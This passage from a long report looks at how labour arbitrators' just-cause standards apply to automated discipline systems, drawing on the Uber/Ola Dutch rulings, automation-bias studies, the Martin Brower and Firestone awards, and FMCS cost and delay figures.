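The lower court had accepted this defence, but the appeal court rejected it. Fountain Court (2023) quotes its finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

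The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and no one disputed this. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The court ordered Uber to tell the other three, at an aggregate level, which factors went into the decisions and how they were weighted. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court considered it disproportionate to withhold everything, because Uber and Ola could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

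The Ola judgment concerned access to information rather than dismissals. According to WageIndicator, the drivers asked for their personal data and information on their fraud scores, their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated trips. The court granted most of their requests.

The Amsterdam court had to decide whether a person had taken part in the decision against the interviewed driver, and the interview was good evidence of that. Under just cause, an arbitrator would also ask whether the driver had committed fraud, and Uber would have to prove it. The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so a company that adds a real interviewer may owe the driver less information. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. In arbitration, adding an interviewer would not reduce the employer's duty to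 state and prove the charge.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, for failing to give two of the drivers the information it had been ordered to provide. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied only further details of the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model.

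In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a separate case, which began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reports that Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated them over low ratings, without any human involvement. This happened between 2020 and 2022, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Uber said that it would appeal, and that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. After the 2023 rulings, it would need to show what those reviewers do and how often they change the outcome.

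### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Even a reviewer with real power may agree with the software because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also missed more errors, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

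The finding about effort applies to workplace software. If supervisors can confirm a flag with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, they will confirm many mistaken flags. An employer could require a written reason whether the supervisor confirms or rejects the flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is.

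Other experiments suggest that people monitoring recommendations are less likely to step in when the recommendations are least accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment on college admissions, cites this finding from earlier work by Sele and Chugunova.

Experience helps, but it does not guarantee a good review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably working as fast as possible. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. A supervisor who used to drive the route may therefore review flags better than a contractor who has never seen it.

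In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Telling reviewers to do more research may not help them catch errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, correct. In one study, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, participants who saw arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the AI had got wrong, but not better overall. This gives some support for putting the worker's account next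 to the automated flag, so that the reviewer reads two explanations of the same event.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they can override the system, train on cases it gets wrong, and face no career penalty for overriding it. An employer can also test its reviewers by mixing in flags it knows are false. If they approve most of these, their approval is weak evidence in any arbitration.

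### Biased and slow reviewers

An employer might object that people are a poor safeguard because they have biases of their own. The evidence partly supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race was one of the factors that predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. A supervisor who can overrule a score may likewise do so only for friends.

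But the same review describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it did not have. *Confirmation bias* offers a similar explanation for the better results in some earlier experiments, where the human reviewers probably knew things the model did not. As models improve, that advantage shrinks for general knowledge, but it lasts longer for facts such as a dentist appointment, which no model can know unless somebody asks or a record exists.

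The strongest case for human review is that it brings in information from the worker, and an employer can get that information while limiting the reviewer's discretion. The employer can let reviewers cancel or reduce a penalty but never increase it, and require them to record their reasons so that the union can compare cases. These limits would not stop favouritism, but they would make it easier to find.

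A language model, rather than a human interviewer, could question the worker in their own language at any hour and write down the answers. This would be a great improvement on sign-off. An arbitrator would still ask whether someone with the power to drop the charge had considered those answers, because a hearing before dismissal is meant to give the worker a chance to change that person's mind.

The objection about speed is weaker. In the earlier example, the detector that monitored 100,000 drivers produced 2,930 flags a month. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, including a call to the driver, the work would take 1,465 hours a month, or about nine full-time staff. At $40 an hour, the reviews would cost roughly 60 cents per driver per month. An employer with far more flags could use most of them only for coaching and investigate only those that could lead to a penalty.

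Some contracts also set a time limit for imposing discipline, and an arbitrator may reduce the penalty or grant the whole grievance if the employer misses it. An employer that installs software to find thousands of breaches therefore needs enough reviewers to review them in time.

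## Equal treatment and proportionate penalties

Once an investigation has confirmed that a worker broke a rule, the employer has to choose a penalty. Under Daugherty's last two questions, the employer must treat workers who commit the same offence equally, and the penalty must be proportionate to the offence and the worker's record.

Equal treatment and proportionate penalties are compatible in principle, because a worker's record is a good reason for a different penalty. Suppose two warehouse workers each prop open a fire door. One has worked there for twenty years without a complaint, and the other has already had two warnings for the same thing. The employer can warn the first and suspend the second without treating either unfairly. *Disparate Treatment in Labor Arbitration* (Dell'Omo and Jones, 1990) quotes a 1964 award in which Daugherty called workers' records the only proper basis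 for penalising the same proven offence differently.

Equal treatment and proportionality conflict when an employer compares only the offences. Software makes this easy, because it can give every worker with the same score the same penalty and keep a log showing that it did. This is equal treatment only if the workers are alike in everything that should affect the penalty.

### The 95% standard at Martin Brower

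Martin Brower of Canada runs a distribution centre in Delta, British Columbia, that supplies only McDonald's Canada. The company holds its pickers and loaders to engineered standards, which are expected times for each task, usually based on a study of the work. Workers must reach 95% of the standard, and the company measures their performance every month.

One of the workers had been at the warehouse for more than 31 years. He had Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts the blood supply to the fingers, so he almost always bid for work in dry goods, the warmest of the warehouse's three zones. In May 2024 the company began to enforce the standards consistently. He met them in only two of the next nine months. The company sent him six disciplinary letters, suspended him more than once, and dismissed him in February 2025. His union, Teamsters Local 31, filed a grievance.

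According to Canadian HR Reporter, the arbitrator, Cathy Knapp, found that the employee could meet the standards. His failures were therefore misconduct, and the company was right to use progressive discipline instead of treating him as unable to do the job. The company lost because of how it applied the discipline, as none of the six letters warned him that he could lose his job for missing the standard.

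The collective agreement also let managers skip or repeat steps to suit the circumstances. They testified that they had moved everyone up the steps in the same way, for consistency, and had not considered his two good months or his seniority. Knapp called this "pro forma approach" flawed. She found the dismissal excessive mainly because the company had kept raising the penalties after he had twice met the standard.

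Good months matter because progressive discipline is supposed to get the worker to improve. If penalties can only go up, a worker who alternates between good and bad months will still be dismissed, only later than one who never improves.

Knapp found other faults on both sides. The company offered training only after each disciplinary meeting, and treated a sarcastic remark by the worker as a refusal. It knew that he avoided the cold zones because of his condition, but never discussed this in depth with him and the union. The worker had turned down heated gloves and taken little part in looking for a solution, which Knapp called unacceptable.

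On 30 April 2026 she replaced the dismissal with a two-day suspension and ordered the company to reinstate him and compensate him for his losses. She said long service "is not a free pass", but gave him three months to build up speed, a meeting to discuss expectations and his condition, and full retraining, including on a warehouse kiosk he had struggled to use.

The award left the standard in place, and the worker will have to meet it. No software chose the penalties at Martin Brower, but managers who move everyone up the same disciplinary steps whatever the circumstances are acting as a simple program would. The award is therefore a good guide to how an arbitrator might treat such a program, at least where the contract gives managers discretion and they don't use it.

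### Whose judgement counts

Knapp could reduce the penalty because arbitrators now review the penalty as well as the worker's guilt. American arbitrators did not always do this. Mittenthal and Vaughn quote a 1945 award by Whitley McCoy, who considered choosing the penalty mainly management's job. He thought an arbitrator should not interfere merely because they would have been more lenient, if management had acted in good faith after a fair investigation and had penalised similar cases similarly. McCoy feared that unions would otherwise take every case to arbitration.

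Harry Platt's 1947 standard of what reasonable people would have done has since displaced McCoy's almost everywhere. Mittenthal and Vaughn offer reasons that they admit are speculation. Arbitrators may have seen themselves as judges, who pass sentence as well as decide guilt. They also took from the criminal courts the idea that punishment should rehabilitate. Platt's standard lets an arbitrator uphold the charge but return the worker to the job without back pay, which gives each side something and helps the arbitrator get hired again.

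An employer whose software had penalised every similar case identically would have met one of the main conditions for winning under McCoy's standard. Under Platt's later standard, identical treatment helps the employer but does not decide the case. Mittenthal and Vaughn note that the more firmly an employer has established a practice of imposing a certain penalty, the more likely an arbitrator is to respect it. Software could establish such a practice within months, but an arbitrator can still find the penalty too harsh if the union never agreed to it.

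Mittenthal and Vaughn think it wrong for an arbitrator to set aside a dismissal out of sympathy alone, without pointing to circumstances that justify a lighter penalty. According to *The Common Law of the Workplace* (St. Antoine, 2005), a handbook by experienced arbitrators, the employer must prove that its penalty was appropriate, and the worker must prove any mitigating factors or unequal treatment.

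### Steps, and offences that skip them

Progressive discipline usually runs from warnings to suspension to dismissal. St. Antoine reports that most arbitrators require it even if the contract doesn't mention it, because discipline is meant to correct rather than punish. It also helps employers, because a union will struggle to argue that dismissal is too harsh for a fifth offence after two warnings and two suspensions. Dell'Omo and Jones studied 192 published awards from 1963 to 1988 in which unions alleged unequal treatment. In 14 of them, the arbitrator noted that the employer had used progressive discipline, and upheld the penalty in 13.

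Progressive discipline works only if workers have time to improve between steps. If a camera recorded three seat-belt offences on a Monday, a badly designed system could issue a warning, a final warning and a suspension that evening, before the driver had a chance to respond to any of them. To avoid this, the system should move a worker up a step only for an offence committed after the worker received the previous penalty.

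Many unions have negotiated clauses that stop the employer from relying on discipline more than a year or two old. A supervisor can comply by ignoring an old letter in the file, but an employer that has fed years of disciplinary history into a risk score may be breaking the clause without anyone noticing.

Some offences are so serious that the employer can dismiss without earlier disciplinary steps. St. Antoine lists theft, physical attacks, wilful and serious safety breaches, gross insubordination and significant crimes at work. City laws that protect app workers make similar exceptions for grave misconduct. Immediate dismissal is justified when a lesser penalty would not protect the employer's legitimate interests, for example because the worker's continued presence would disrupt the business.

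Arbitrators do not simply accept the employer's label for an offence. St. Antoine describes a coffee shop that fired a worker for stealing a can of orange juice worth 58 cents. The dismissal stood because pilfering there was a serious problem and hard to detect, and the shop consistently enforced a well-publicised zero-tolerance policy. In many other workplaces, such a small theft would call only for progressive discipline. Canadian HR Reporter's *Arbitrator orders reinstatement of 24-year employee* describes a March 2026 award in the case of a butcher whom the meat processor Cargill accused of urging co-workers to walk off the job. The arbitrator thought he deserved serious discipline but replaced his dismissal with a six-month unpaid suspension.

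If software sorts incidents into categories, the category can decide whether a worker gets any warning. Autoliv, the car-parts manufacturer, called an overlong break "time theft". A person should therefore confirm any label that allows the employer to skip disciplinary steps.

### What counts in a worker's favour

Long service carries particular weight among the mitigating factors that can justify a lighter penalty when the worker faces dismissal. In *William Scott*, the labour board explained that a collective agreement gives workers a firmer claim to their jobs than an individual contract does, and that it lets them build up benefits such as seniority and pension credits, so they lose more when they are dismissed.

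Cooper and colleagues recorded why arbitrators reduced the penalty in 454 of the Minnesota awards they studied. Many awards gave more than one reason. The last column of the table is an estimate of where an employer would normally have to look.

| Reason for the lighter penalty | Share of the 454 awards | Where the employer would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too severe for the offence | 34% | Nowhere; it is a judgement |
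| Good work record | 33% | Personnel file |
| No progressive discipline | 27% | Disciplinary records |
| Length of service | 23% | Personnel file |
| No serious harm | 14% | Incident report |
| Worker acted in good faith | 13% | The worker's account |
| Rehabilitation, for example from addiction | 11% | The worker or a doctor |
| Provocation | 5% | The worker and witnesses |

Three of the four most common reasons are already in the employer's files. A program could check for them before recommending a dismissal, and would be less likely than a busy manager to overlook them. Martin Brower's managers knew about the warehouse worker's seniority and his two good months, but gave them no weight. Software that displayed both facts beside the proposed penalty would have made them harder to ignore.

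Deciding how much each fact should count is much harder. There is no agreed figure for how many years of service outweigh a given offence. In the Dell'Omo and Jones study, arbitrators upheld the employer's penalty in only 5% of the cases where individual factors such as service and past record favoured the worker, compared with 77% where they counted against the worker. But the unions and employers had argued over those factors case by case.

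### Points systems

Employers used fixed penalties long before they had AI. Under a no-fault attendance plan, each absence adds points whatever the worker's reason, unless it belongs to a listed category such as protected medical leave. Each point total brings a set penalty.

Mittenthal and Vaughn think most no-fault attendance plans appear to violate just cause. An arbitrator would normally ask whether the absence was misconduct and whether the penalty was reasonable. Under a no-fault plan, the arbitrator asks only whether the worker was absent and whether a listed exception applies, which they call a "hollow mechanical function". St. Antoine is more accepting, because an employer needs people to turn up and may discipline someone for repeated unexcused absences even if each has a plausible explanation.

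Arbitrators often uphold penalties imposed under attendance points systems, especially if the union agreed to the system. Bloomberg Law reports a March 2026 ruling on a mechanic whom the transport company Transdev had dismissed for lateness and absence. The points system was part of the collective agreement. The union alleged clerical errors in the count, but the arbitrator, Dinah Wagner, found that the mechanic had legitimately received enough points for dismissal.

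When a contract clearly fixes the penalty for an offence, arbitrators apply it and decide only whether the worker committed the offence. St. Antoine gives the example of a college that fired a 30-year employee for stealing a box of soap worth $5. The contract barred arbitrators from reducing a penalty once they had found the worker guilty, so the dismissal stood. Mittenthal and Vaughn point out that a less clear clause, such as one under which an offence "will subject employees to discharge", may leave an arbitrator some room to choose a lesser penalty.

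A last-chance agreement has a similar effect for one worker, who keeps the job on the condition that another offence will mean dismissal. Cooper and colleagues found that employers won 71% of the Minnesota cases involving such agreements, compared with 48% of the others. The arbitrator can normally still decide whether the final offence happened, which is especially important when the evidence is an automated flag.

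Employers sometimes win arbitrations under discipline policies they wrote alone. In February 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that the arbitrator Perry Zirkel had upheld a dismissal at International Paper under a progressive discipline policy the union had never negotiated. Zirkel reasoned that the management-rights clause allowed the company to design the policy as it had. A union that wants a say in automated penalties should therefore not rely on a general just-cause clause.

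### Two Firestone cases

On 18 April 2023, arbitrator Bradley Areheart ruled on two dismissals at a Firestone roofing-products plant in Arkansas. He upheld the one made under the attendance programme and overturned the other.

*Labor Arbitration Decision, Firestone Building Prods. Co.* (Areheart, 2023) concerns an attendance programme with stepped penalties. Four unexcused absences in six months led to counselling. After that, each further absence within six months of the last penalty moved the worker up a step, from a written warning to a reprimand, then a final warning, then dismissal. Workers left the programme after six months without an absence, but anyone who returned to it within a year started at the reprimand.

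The company's records were poor. It had no document showing that it had counselled the man in December 2019. It first gave February 2020 as the date he had left the programme, then said this was a typing error for June. If February had been right, he would have restarted at counselling in May 2021 and would not have reached dismissal that August.

Areheart counted the unexcused absences in the spreadsheets himself and found 27 between July 2018 and August 2021, none of which the man disputed. The programme allowed dismissal after as few as eight. Areheart concluded that the errors had helped the man and were therefore harmless. He noted that the union might have argued that the company had given up its right to enforce the programme strictly by applying it so loosely, but the union had not done so.

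By the arbitrator's list of dates, software that applied the steps exactly would have dismissed the man in August 2019, two years earlier, unless earlier warnings had changed his behaviour. The managers' slowness gave him extra time and produced the wide margin that made the errors harmless. An automated system removes that margin because it acts as soon as a worker reaches the limit. Most workers it dismisses would have exactly enough points, so a single miscounted absence could decide the case. An employer with such a system should not expect arbitrators to excuse its counting errors as readily as Areheart excused Firestone's.

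The second award, also titled *Labor Arbitration Decision, Firestone Building Prods. Co* (2023), concerned a boiler operator with more than eight years' service. On a night shift in May 2022 he began refuelling a generator, then walked about 100 feet away to fix a faulty temperature reading and forgot the nozzle. When he returned 15 or 20 minutes later, about 40 gallons of diesel had spilled. He reported the spill at once and helped clean it up. The company paid a contractor $10,000 to finish the cleanup, and an environmental manager testified that the fumes could have exploded near the boiler.

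Areheart accepted that the man had been negligent but found dismissal disproportionate. No rule had required workers to stay with equipment while it refuelled until the company issued one five days after the spill, the day before it dismissed him. He was sorry, he had been trying to do his job, and he had a good record apart from counselling over a fall in which he hurt only himself. The company had also broken the contract by failing to offer him union representation. Areheart ordered it to reinstate him with back pay, less any unemployment benefits.

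Equal treatment was also an issue. In 2015 the company had suspended another worker for three days after he let 1,000 gallons of oil spill. It said it had been unable to confirm that worker's training, whereas the boiler operator had taken courses on preventing spills. It also said the plant's new owner took environmental risks more seriously. These differences are real, but they hardly explain the gap between a three-day suspension and dismissal.

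Areheart classed both absences and negligence as lesser offences, for which a single act rarely justifies dismissal. The first man had dozens of absences and had already been through several disciplinary steps, while the boiler operator had made one mistake. A system that scored each incident by its cost would probably have reversed the results, since a $10,000 spill would score much worse than a missed shift.

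### Penalising the same event twice

Double jeopardy means punishing someone twice for the same offence. The constitutional ban applies only to governments, but St. Antoine notes that arbitrators have extended the protection to private employees. Bloomberg Law reported in May 2026 that the steel forging company ATI Ladish had lost a case on this ground. After finding that an apprentice millwright had falsified his time records, the company cancelled his apprenticeship and demoted him to labourer. About six weeks later it suspended and then dismissed him for the same conduct, although it had discovered no new facts. The arbitrator, Cary Morgen, found that the apprentice had knowingly submitted false records, but held that the company lacked just cause to dismiss him.

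Progressive discipline does not break this rule, since an employer may consider earlier penalties when deciding how severely to punish a new offence. Points systems generally comply too, since a worker reaches the next points total only by being absent again.

A score that keeps old events in its calculation can easily break the rule against punishing a worker twice for the same offense. Suppose a driver's score starts at 100, events count for 90 days, and any month that ends below 85 brings a penalty. In March the driver loses 20 points for holding a phone once, and the company suspends the driver for a day. In April the driver loses two points for braking hard once. The score is now 78, so the system issues a three-day suspension for a second month below the limit. The braking alone would have left the score at 98, and without it the score would still have been 80, low enough for the same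 penalty. The company has therefore punished the driver again for the phone incident.

The driver can no longer correct what happened in March, although an employer might argue that the score measures how safe a driver is now, so a second low score is a new failure. The remedy is to recalculate the score without events that the company has already punished. If the result is still below 85, there is a new offence, and the employer can consider the March suspension when choosing the penalty.

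After a software update, a better model may review old footage and rate a known incident as more serious than before. The facts have not changed, so the new rating should not justify a second penalty. If the model finds a separate offence that nobody had seen, double jeopardy would not protect the worker, although the delay in raising it might.

### Are fixed rules fairer?

Supporters of automated penalties can make a good argument from equal treatment:

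1. Workers who commit the same offence should receive the same penalty.
2. Managers who can choose the penalty will sometimes favour friends or act on prejudice.
3. Software that applies a fixed rule does not know or care who the worker is.
4. Workers whom the rule puts in the same category are alike in every way that should affect the penalty.
5. Fixed rules are therefore fairer than managers' discretion.

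Nobody in these cases disputes that similar offences deserve similar penalties. There is also good reason to distrust managers' discretion. The two Firestone spills brought very different penalties, and Dell'Omo and Jones found that arbitrators agreed with the union in 146 of the 162 cases where it alleged inconsistent penalties. These were published awards in which the issue was important enough for a ruling, so they do not show how common favouritism is. Arbitrators still upheld the penalty in 45 of the 146. In 34 of those, the union had compared the worker with people whose cases were not really similar, so a uniform penalty would have been a mistake.

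Arbitrators have discretion too, and Mittenthal and Vaughn admit that the result of a dismissal case probably depends on the arbitrator's own values. An employer can fairly complain that an unpredictable arbitrator reviews the decisions of its consistent system.

Software that ignores who the worker is can still hurt one group more than another, because somebody chose what to measure and where to set the limit. A standard based on walking speed, for instance, is harder on older workers. A bad rule affects everyone, but a union can find the problem in one written rule and bargain to change it much more easily than it can examine thousands of decisions by supervisors.

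The argument fails mostly because it assumes that workers in the same category are alike. At Martin Brower, one man had 31 years of service, had met the standard twice and had a condition that made cold work difficult, yet he was on the same disciplinary steps as everyone else. His managers avoided favouritism but still treated him unfairly. The arbitrator Burton Turkus wrote, in an award that Dell'Omo and Jones quote, that even-handed discipline does not require "rigid, mechanical uniformity".

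Attendance plans come closest to meeting the assumption. An absence disrupts work whatever the reason, the list of exceptions covers the most important excuses, and a worker can usually clear the record by turning up. This helps explain why arbitrators tolerate these plans. A monthly productivity score fits less well because it does not show why a worker fell short.

An employer could add some mitigating factors to its rule. A worker who met the standard for a month could move down a disciplinary step, and long service could add an extra warning before suspension. This would have fixed much of what went wrong at Martin Brower, and everyone would know the terms in advance. But no list will include every excuse, and each addition would make the rule harder to explain to workers.

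The balance between fixed rules and individual judgment also depends on the penalty. A mistaken warning is easy to withdraw, and managers are probably more likely to be lenient with friends over small matters, so the case for fixed rules is strong at the early steps. Dismissal does far more damage to the worker and happens less often, so the employer has more reason and more time to consider each case individually. Mittenthal and Vaughn observe that unions, too, object to fixed penalties mainly when the penalty is dismissal.

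Individual decisions would bring back some risk of favouritism, but a log of them would help to expose it. Suppose a year's log shows that managers reduced automatic dismissals to suspensions for 40% of day-shift workers but only 10% of night-shift workers with similar records. The union would then have much better evidence of unequal treatment than supervisors' memories usually provide, and the employer would have to explain the difference.

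## The neutral arbitrator, the remedy and the cost

Even if an employer gives notice, investigates and chooses its penalty carefully, the union may still think the employer got the case wrong. An arbitrator then decides. Workers have good reason to ask who chose the arbitrator and who pays the bill.

### Choosing and paying the arbitrator

US employers and unions often find an arbitrator through the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), an agency that helps settle labour disputes. FMCS's *The Arbitration Program* (2026) describes a roster of about 1,000 private arbitrators. Applicants generally submit five awards they have written and five letters of recommendation, two from labour, two from management and one from a neutral party. Arbitrators on the roster may not act as advocates or one-sided consultants in labour or employment relations. For $100, the parties receive a list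 of arbitrators with their biographies and fees within ten minutes, and choose one arbitrator from it.

The employer and the union usually split the arbitrator's fee. Under some contracts the loser pays all of it, which discourages weak cases but also makes a small union nervous about bringing strong ones.

Arbitrators stay neutral mostly because they need both unions and employers to choose them again. Both sides keep track of how they rule, and if an arbitrator always favoured employers, unions would soon strike that name from every list.

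This safeguard disappears if an app company sets up its own appeal panel. The company would appear before the panel thousands of times and each driver only once, so only the company would know how each panel member usually rules. If the company paid the whole fee, the panel would also depend on it for work. Splitting the fee would remove that dependence, but most drivers could not afford to appeal. To copy the union model, drivers would need an organisation that helps choose the arbitrators, keeps track of their rulings and shares the cost.

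Whoever controls the roster can also affect neutrality. Wagner (2026), in *Trump could get power to remove arbitrators handling federal worker grievances*, reported on 4 December that FMCS wants to tighten the qualifications for these arbitrators and let the president, who heads the employer's side in these cases, remove them from its roster. Federal unions can decline to pick an arbitrator they distrust, but they cannot take away the arbitrator's other cases.

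### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Critics say that arbitrators who rely on both sides for work will give each side something, typically by reinstating the worker without back pay. Mittenthal and Vaughn concede that this incentive exists.

The Minnesota dismissal awards give the charge limited support. Employers won outright in 52% of them, so arbitrators there were often willing to rule entirely for one side. The figures cannot show whether some arbitrators give each side clear wins in turn. Many reduced penalties are also correct. The Martin Brower warehouse worker, for example, had missed the standard, but dismissal was excessive.

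Another charge is that arbitrators favour workers. The Washington Times (2022) reported a study in which arbitrators overturned 58% of the federal dismissals they heard, while the Merit Systems Protection Board, a government body that hears similar appeals, reinstated workers in 28%. James Sherk, who favours making federal workers easier to fire, told the paper that people deciding these cases should not have a financial incentive to rule for employees. But agencies help to choose the arbitrators too, so arbitrators have an incentive to please both sides. Unions also drop many weak cases before arbitration, while employees can appeal to the Board without such screening. The gap in rates is therefore poor evidence of bias, though it doesn't rule bias out.

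An arbitrator who is unsure how severe the penalty should be can reasonably settle on something in between, but compromise does more harm when the dispute is about facts. Suppose a camera system flags a driver for holding a phone, the driver denies it, and the arbitrator cannot decide who is right. The employer has the burden of proof and has not met it, so the driver should get the job back with full pay rather than a suspension.

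### What a worker can win

An arbitrator who finds no just cause for a dismissal will usually order the employer to reinstate the worker, normally with seniority intact. Back pay covers the wages lost, minus what the worker earned elsewhere. A worker on $1,000 a week who was out for a year and earned $20,000 elsewhere would receive $32,000. If the worker did something wrong but not enough to justify dismissal, the arbitrator may substitute a warning or suspension and reduce the back pay to match. Canadian arbitrators sometimes award money instead of reinstatement when they think the working relationship is beyond repair.

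The award may also order the employer to clear the worker's record. With paper files, this means removing a letter from a folder. A false flag from an automated system may have spread to a safety score, a risk ranking, a vendor's database and perhaps the data used to train the next model. If the employer reinstates a driver but leaves the flag in the score, the software may dismiss the driver again within weeks. The order should therefore require the employer to delete the flag wherever it affects the worker, recalculate the score and have the vendor do the same.

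Evidence on how reinstated workers fare is old. In 1983 the legal scholar Paul Weiler reported that when the National Labor Relations Board ordered employers to take workers back, only about 40% of the workers accepted, and nearly 80% of those who returned had left within a year or two. Many blamed their employer's treatment of them. Most of these workers had lost their jobs during union organising drives and went back to workplaces with no union. Studies of workers reinstated by arbitrators are small but generally found better results, as one would expect where a steward is present and the employer needs just cause for the next dismissal.

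An app driver whose account reopens has no resentful supervisor to face, but the allocation software could still offer fewer or worse trips, and the driver would have no easy way to notice. Someone would have to compare the driver's offers before and after the dismissal to check that the company had complied.

### How little a court can change

The Steelworkers Trilogy established that US courts should not second-guess arbitrators' awards, and *United Paperworkers v. Misco* (1987) is a strong example of this deference. Isiah Cooper ran a hazardous cutting machine at a Louisiana paper plant. Police found him in the back seat of another man's car in the company car park, with a lit marijuana cigarette in the front ashtray, and the company fired him for having drugs on its premises. It learned only later that police had also found traces of marijuana in Cooper's own car. The arbitrator refused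 to consider this because the company had not known it when it fired him, and ordered the company to reinstate him with back pay.

Two lower courts refused to enforce the award, partly because drug use around such machinery is dangerous. The Supreme Court reversed them. As long as an arbitrator is "even arguably construing or applying the contract", serious errors are not enough for a court to overturn the award. A court can refuse to enforce an award that would violate public policy, but the policy must be explicit and come from laws and legal precedents, not from a judge's general sense of what is safe.

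An employer facing a grievance could now use software to search three years of footage for better reasons for the dismissal. After *Misco*, an arbitrator may ignore those reasons and judge the dismissal on what the employer knew at the time.

In *Osram Sylvania, Inc. v. Teamsters Local Union 528* (1996), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, restored an arbitration award in favor of Lonnie Robinson, a forklift driver. He had driven into a stack of pallets and reported an injury. After his doctor cleared him for normal work, he made a rude remark about the company's papers to the doctor's secretary, then gave his manager an out-of-date slip restricting him to light duties. The company fired him, without a warning, for these incidents and his overall safety record.

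The arbitrator accepted that Robinson had apparently been deceptive and deserved some discipline, but found no just cause for dismissal because the company applied its discipline selectively. A district court threw out the award. On appeal, the company objected that the arbitrator had compared Robinson with a worker whose incident happened more than 100 days after Robinson's dismissal. The appeals court allowed the comparison because an employer's later treatment of other workers can show whether it is being consistent, even though a worker's own conduct after dismissal cannot show whether the dismissal was just.

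A union challenging an automated penalty should ask for the system's log from after the dismissal as well as before it. If managers cancelled the same kind of flag for six other drivers the following month, an arbitrator may take that into account.

Courts' deference to arbitrators can hurt the worker just as easily. If an arbitrator misunderstands a detector's accuracy figure and upholds a dismissal that the evidence does not support, a US court would almost certainly enforce that award too. The union therefore has to explain the error rates at the hearing.

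### Outcomes, delay and cost

How often workers win dismissal cases depends on whether a reduced penalty counts as a win. Bloomberg Law's *Union Arbitration Wins in Firing Disputes Hit 10-Year High* (2024) found that in 2019 unions won 26% of dismissal awards in cases run by the American Arbitration Association and FMCS. That was their best year before 2020, when their share fell to a low point before rising to a ten-year high. In Minnesota, employers failed to win outright in 48% of dismissal cases. The two figures are compatible if Bloomberg Law counted only clear union wins, since many awards reduce the penalty without clearing the worker.

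The delays are long. FMCS's *Time between Milestones* (2025) gives averages for the 2025 fiscal year, across grievances of all kinds.

| Step | Average days |
|---|---|
| Filing the grievance to requesting a list of arbitrators | 113 |
| Request to receiving the list | 1 |
| Receiving the list to appointing an arbitrator | 55 |
| Appointment to hearing | 155 |
| Hearing to award | 90 |

The average time from request to award was 320 days, slightly more than the sum of the steps, presumably because the averages cover different sets of cases. With the 113 days before the request, the total is about 434 days, or 14 months. The wait for a hearing is the longest step. Of the 90 days after the hearing, 53 pass before the parties file their final written arguments, so the arbitrator takes only about five weeks.

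Arbitrators charge by the day. According to FMCS's *Average Arbitrator Per Diem Rates* (2025), the average rate was $1,240 in Alabama and $2,362 in California, where individual rates ranged from $1,000 to $4,000. If a California arbitrator spends one day on the hearing and three on reading and writing, the fee is about $9,450, or $4,725 for each side. Lawyers, a transcript and time off work for witnesses are extra.

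A union can spread this cost over hundreds of members' dues, but a courier with no account and no income cannot.

### Whether arbitration could handle a platform's volume

Between the start of the fiscal year in October 2025 and 17 July 2026, FMCS (2026) sent out 8,078 lists of arbitrators and made 2,621 appointments, a rate of about 3,300 appointments a year. Many of those cases settle before an award. FMCS expects around 2,000 award reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Arbitrators Report Fees* (2025).

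In the earlier example of 100,000 drivers and a phone detector, about 940 confirmed flags remained each month after an independent second check, or roughly 11,300 a year. The table assumes, harshly, that each one leads to a driver losing their account, and shows how many cases would follow if every driver who appealed went to full arbitration.

| Drivers on the platform | Share who go to arbitration | Cases a year | Compared with all FMCS appointments |
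|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,130 | One third |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5,650 | 1.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 11,300 | 3.4 times |

The share of drivers who would go to arbitration is a guess, and it affects the estimate more than anything else. More drivers would appeal if it were free, and fewer would have a reason to appeal if the internal review were careful.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it looks. At $9,450 a case, arbitrators' fees for 1,130 cases would total about $10.7 million, or about $9 a month for each driver on the platform. Investigating every flag internally would cost about 60 cents per driver per month, so a company has good reason to catch its mistakes before they reach arbitration.

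Finding enough arbitrators would be harder. At four days a case, 11,300 cases would take each arbitrator on the FMCS roster about 45 days a year, for one type of offence at one company. The drivers would also wait without income. Fourteen months is a long wait for a unionised warehouse worker, and most drivers would have found other work long before the award.

### Faster forms

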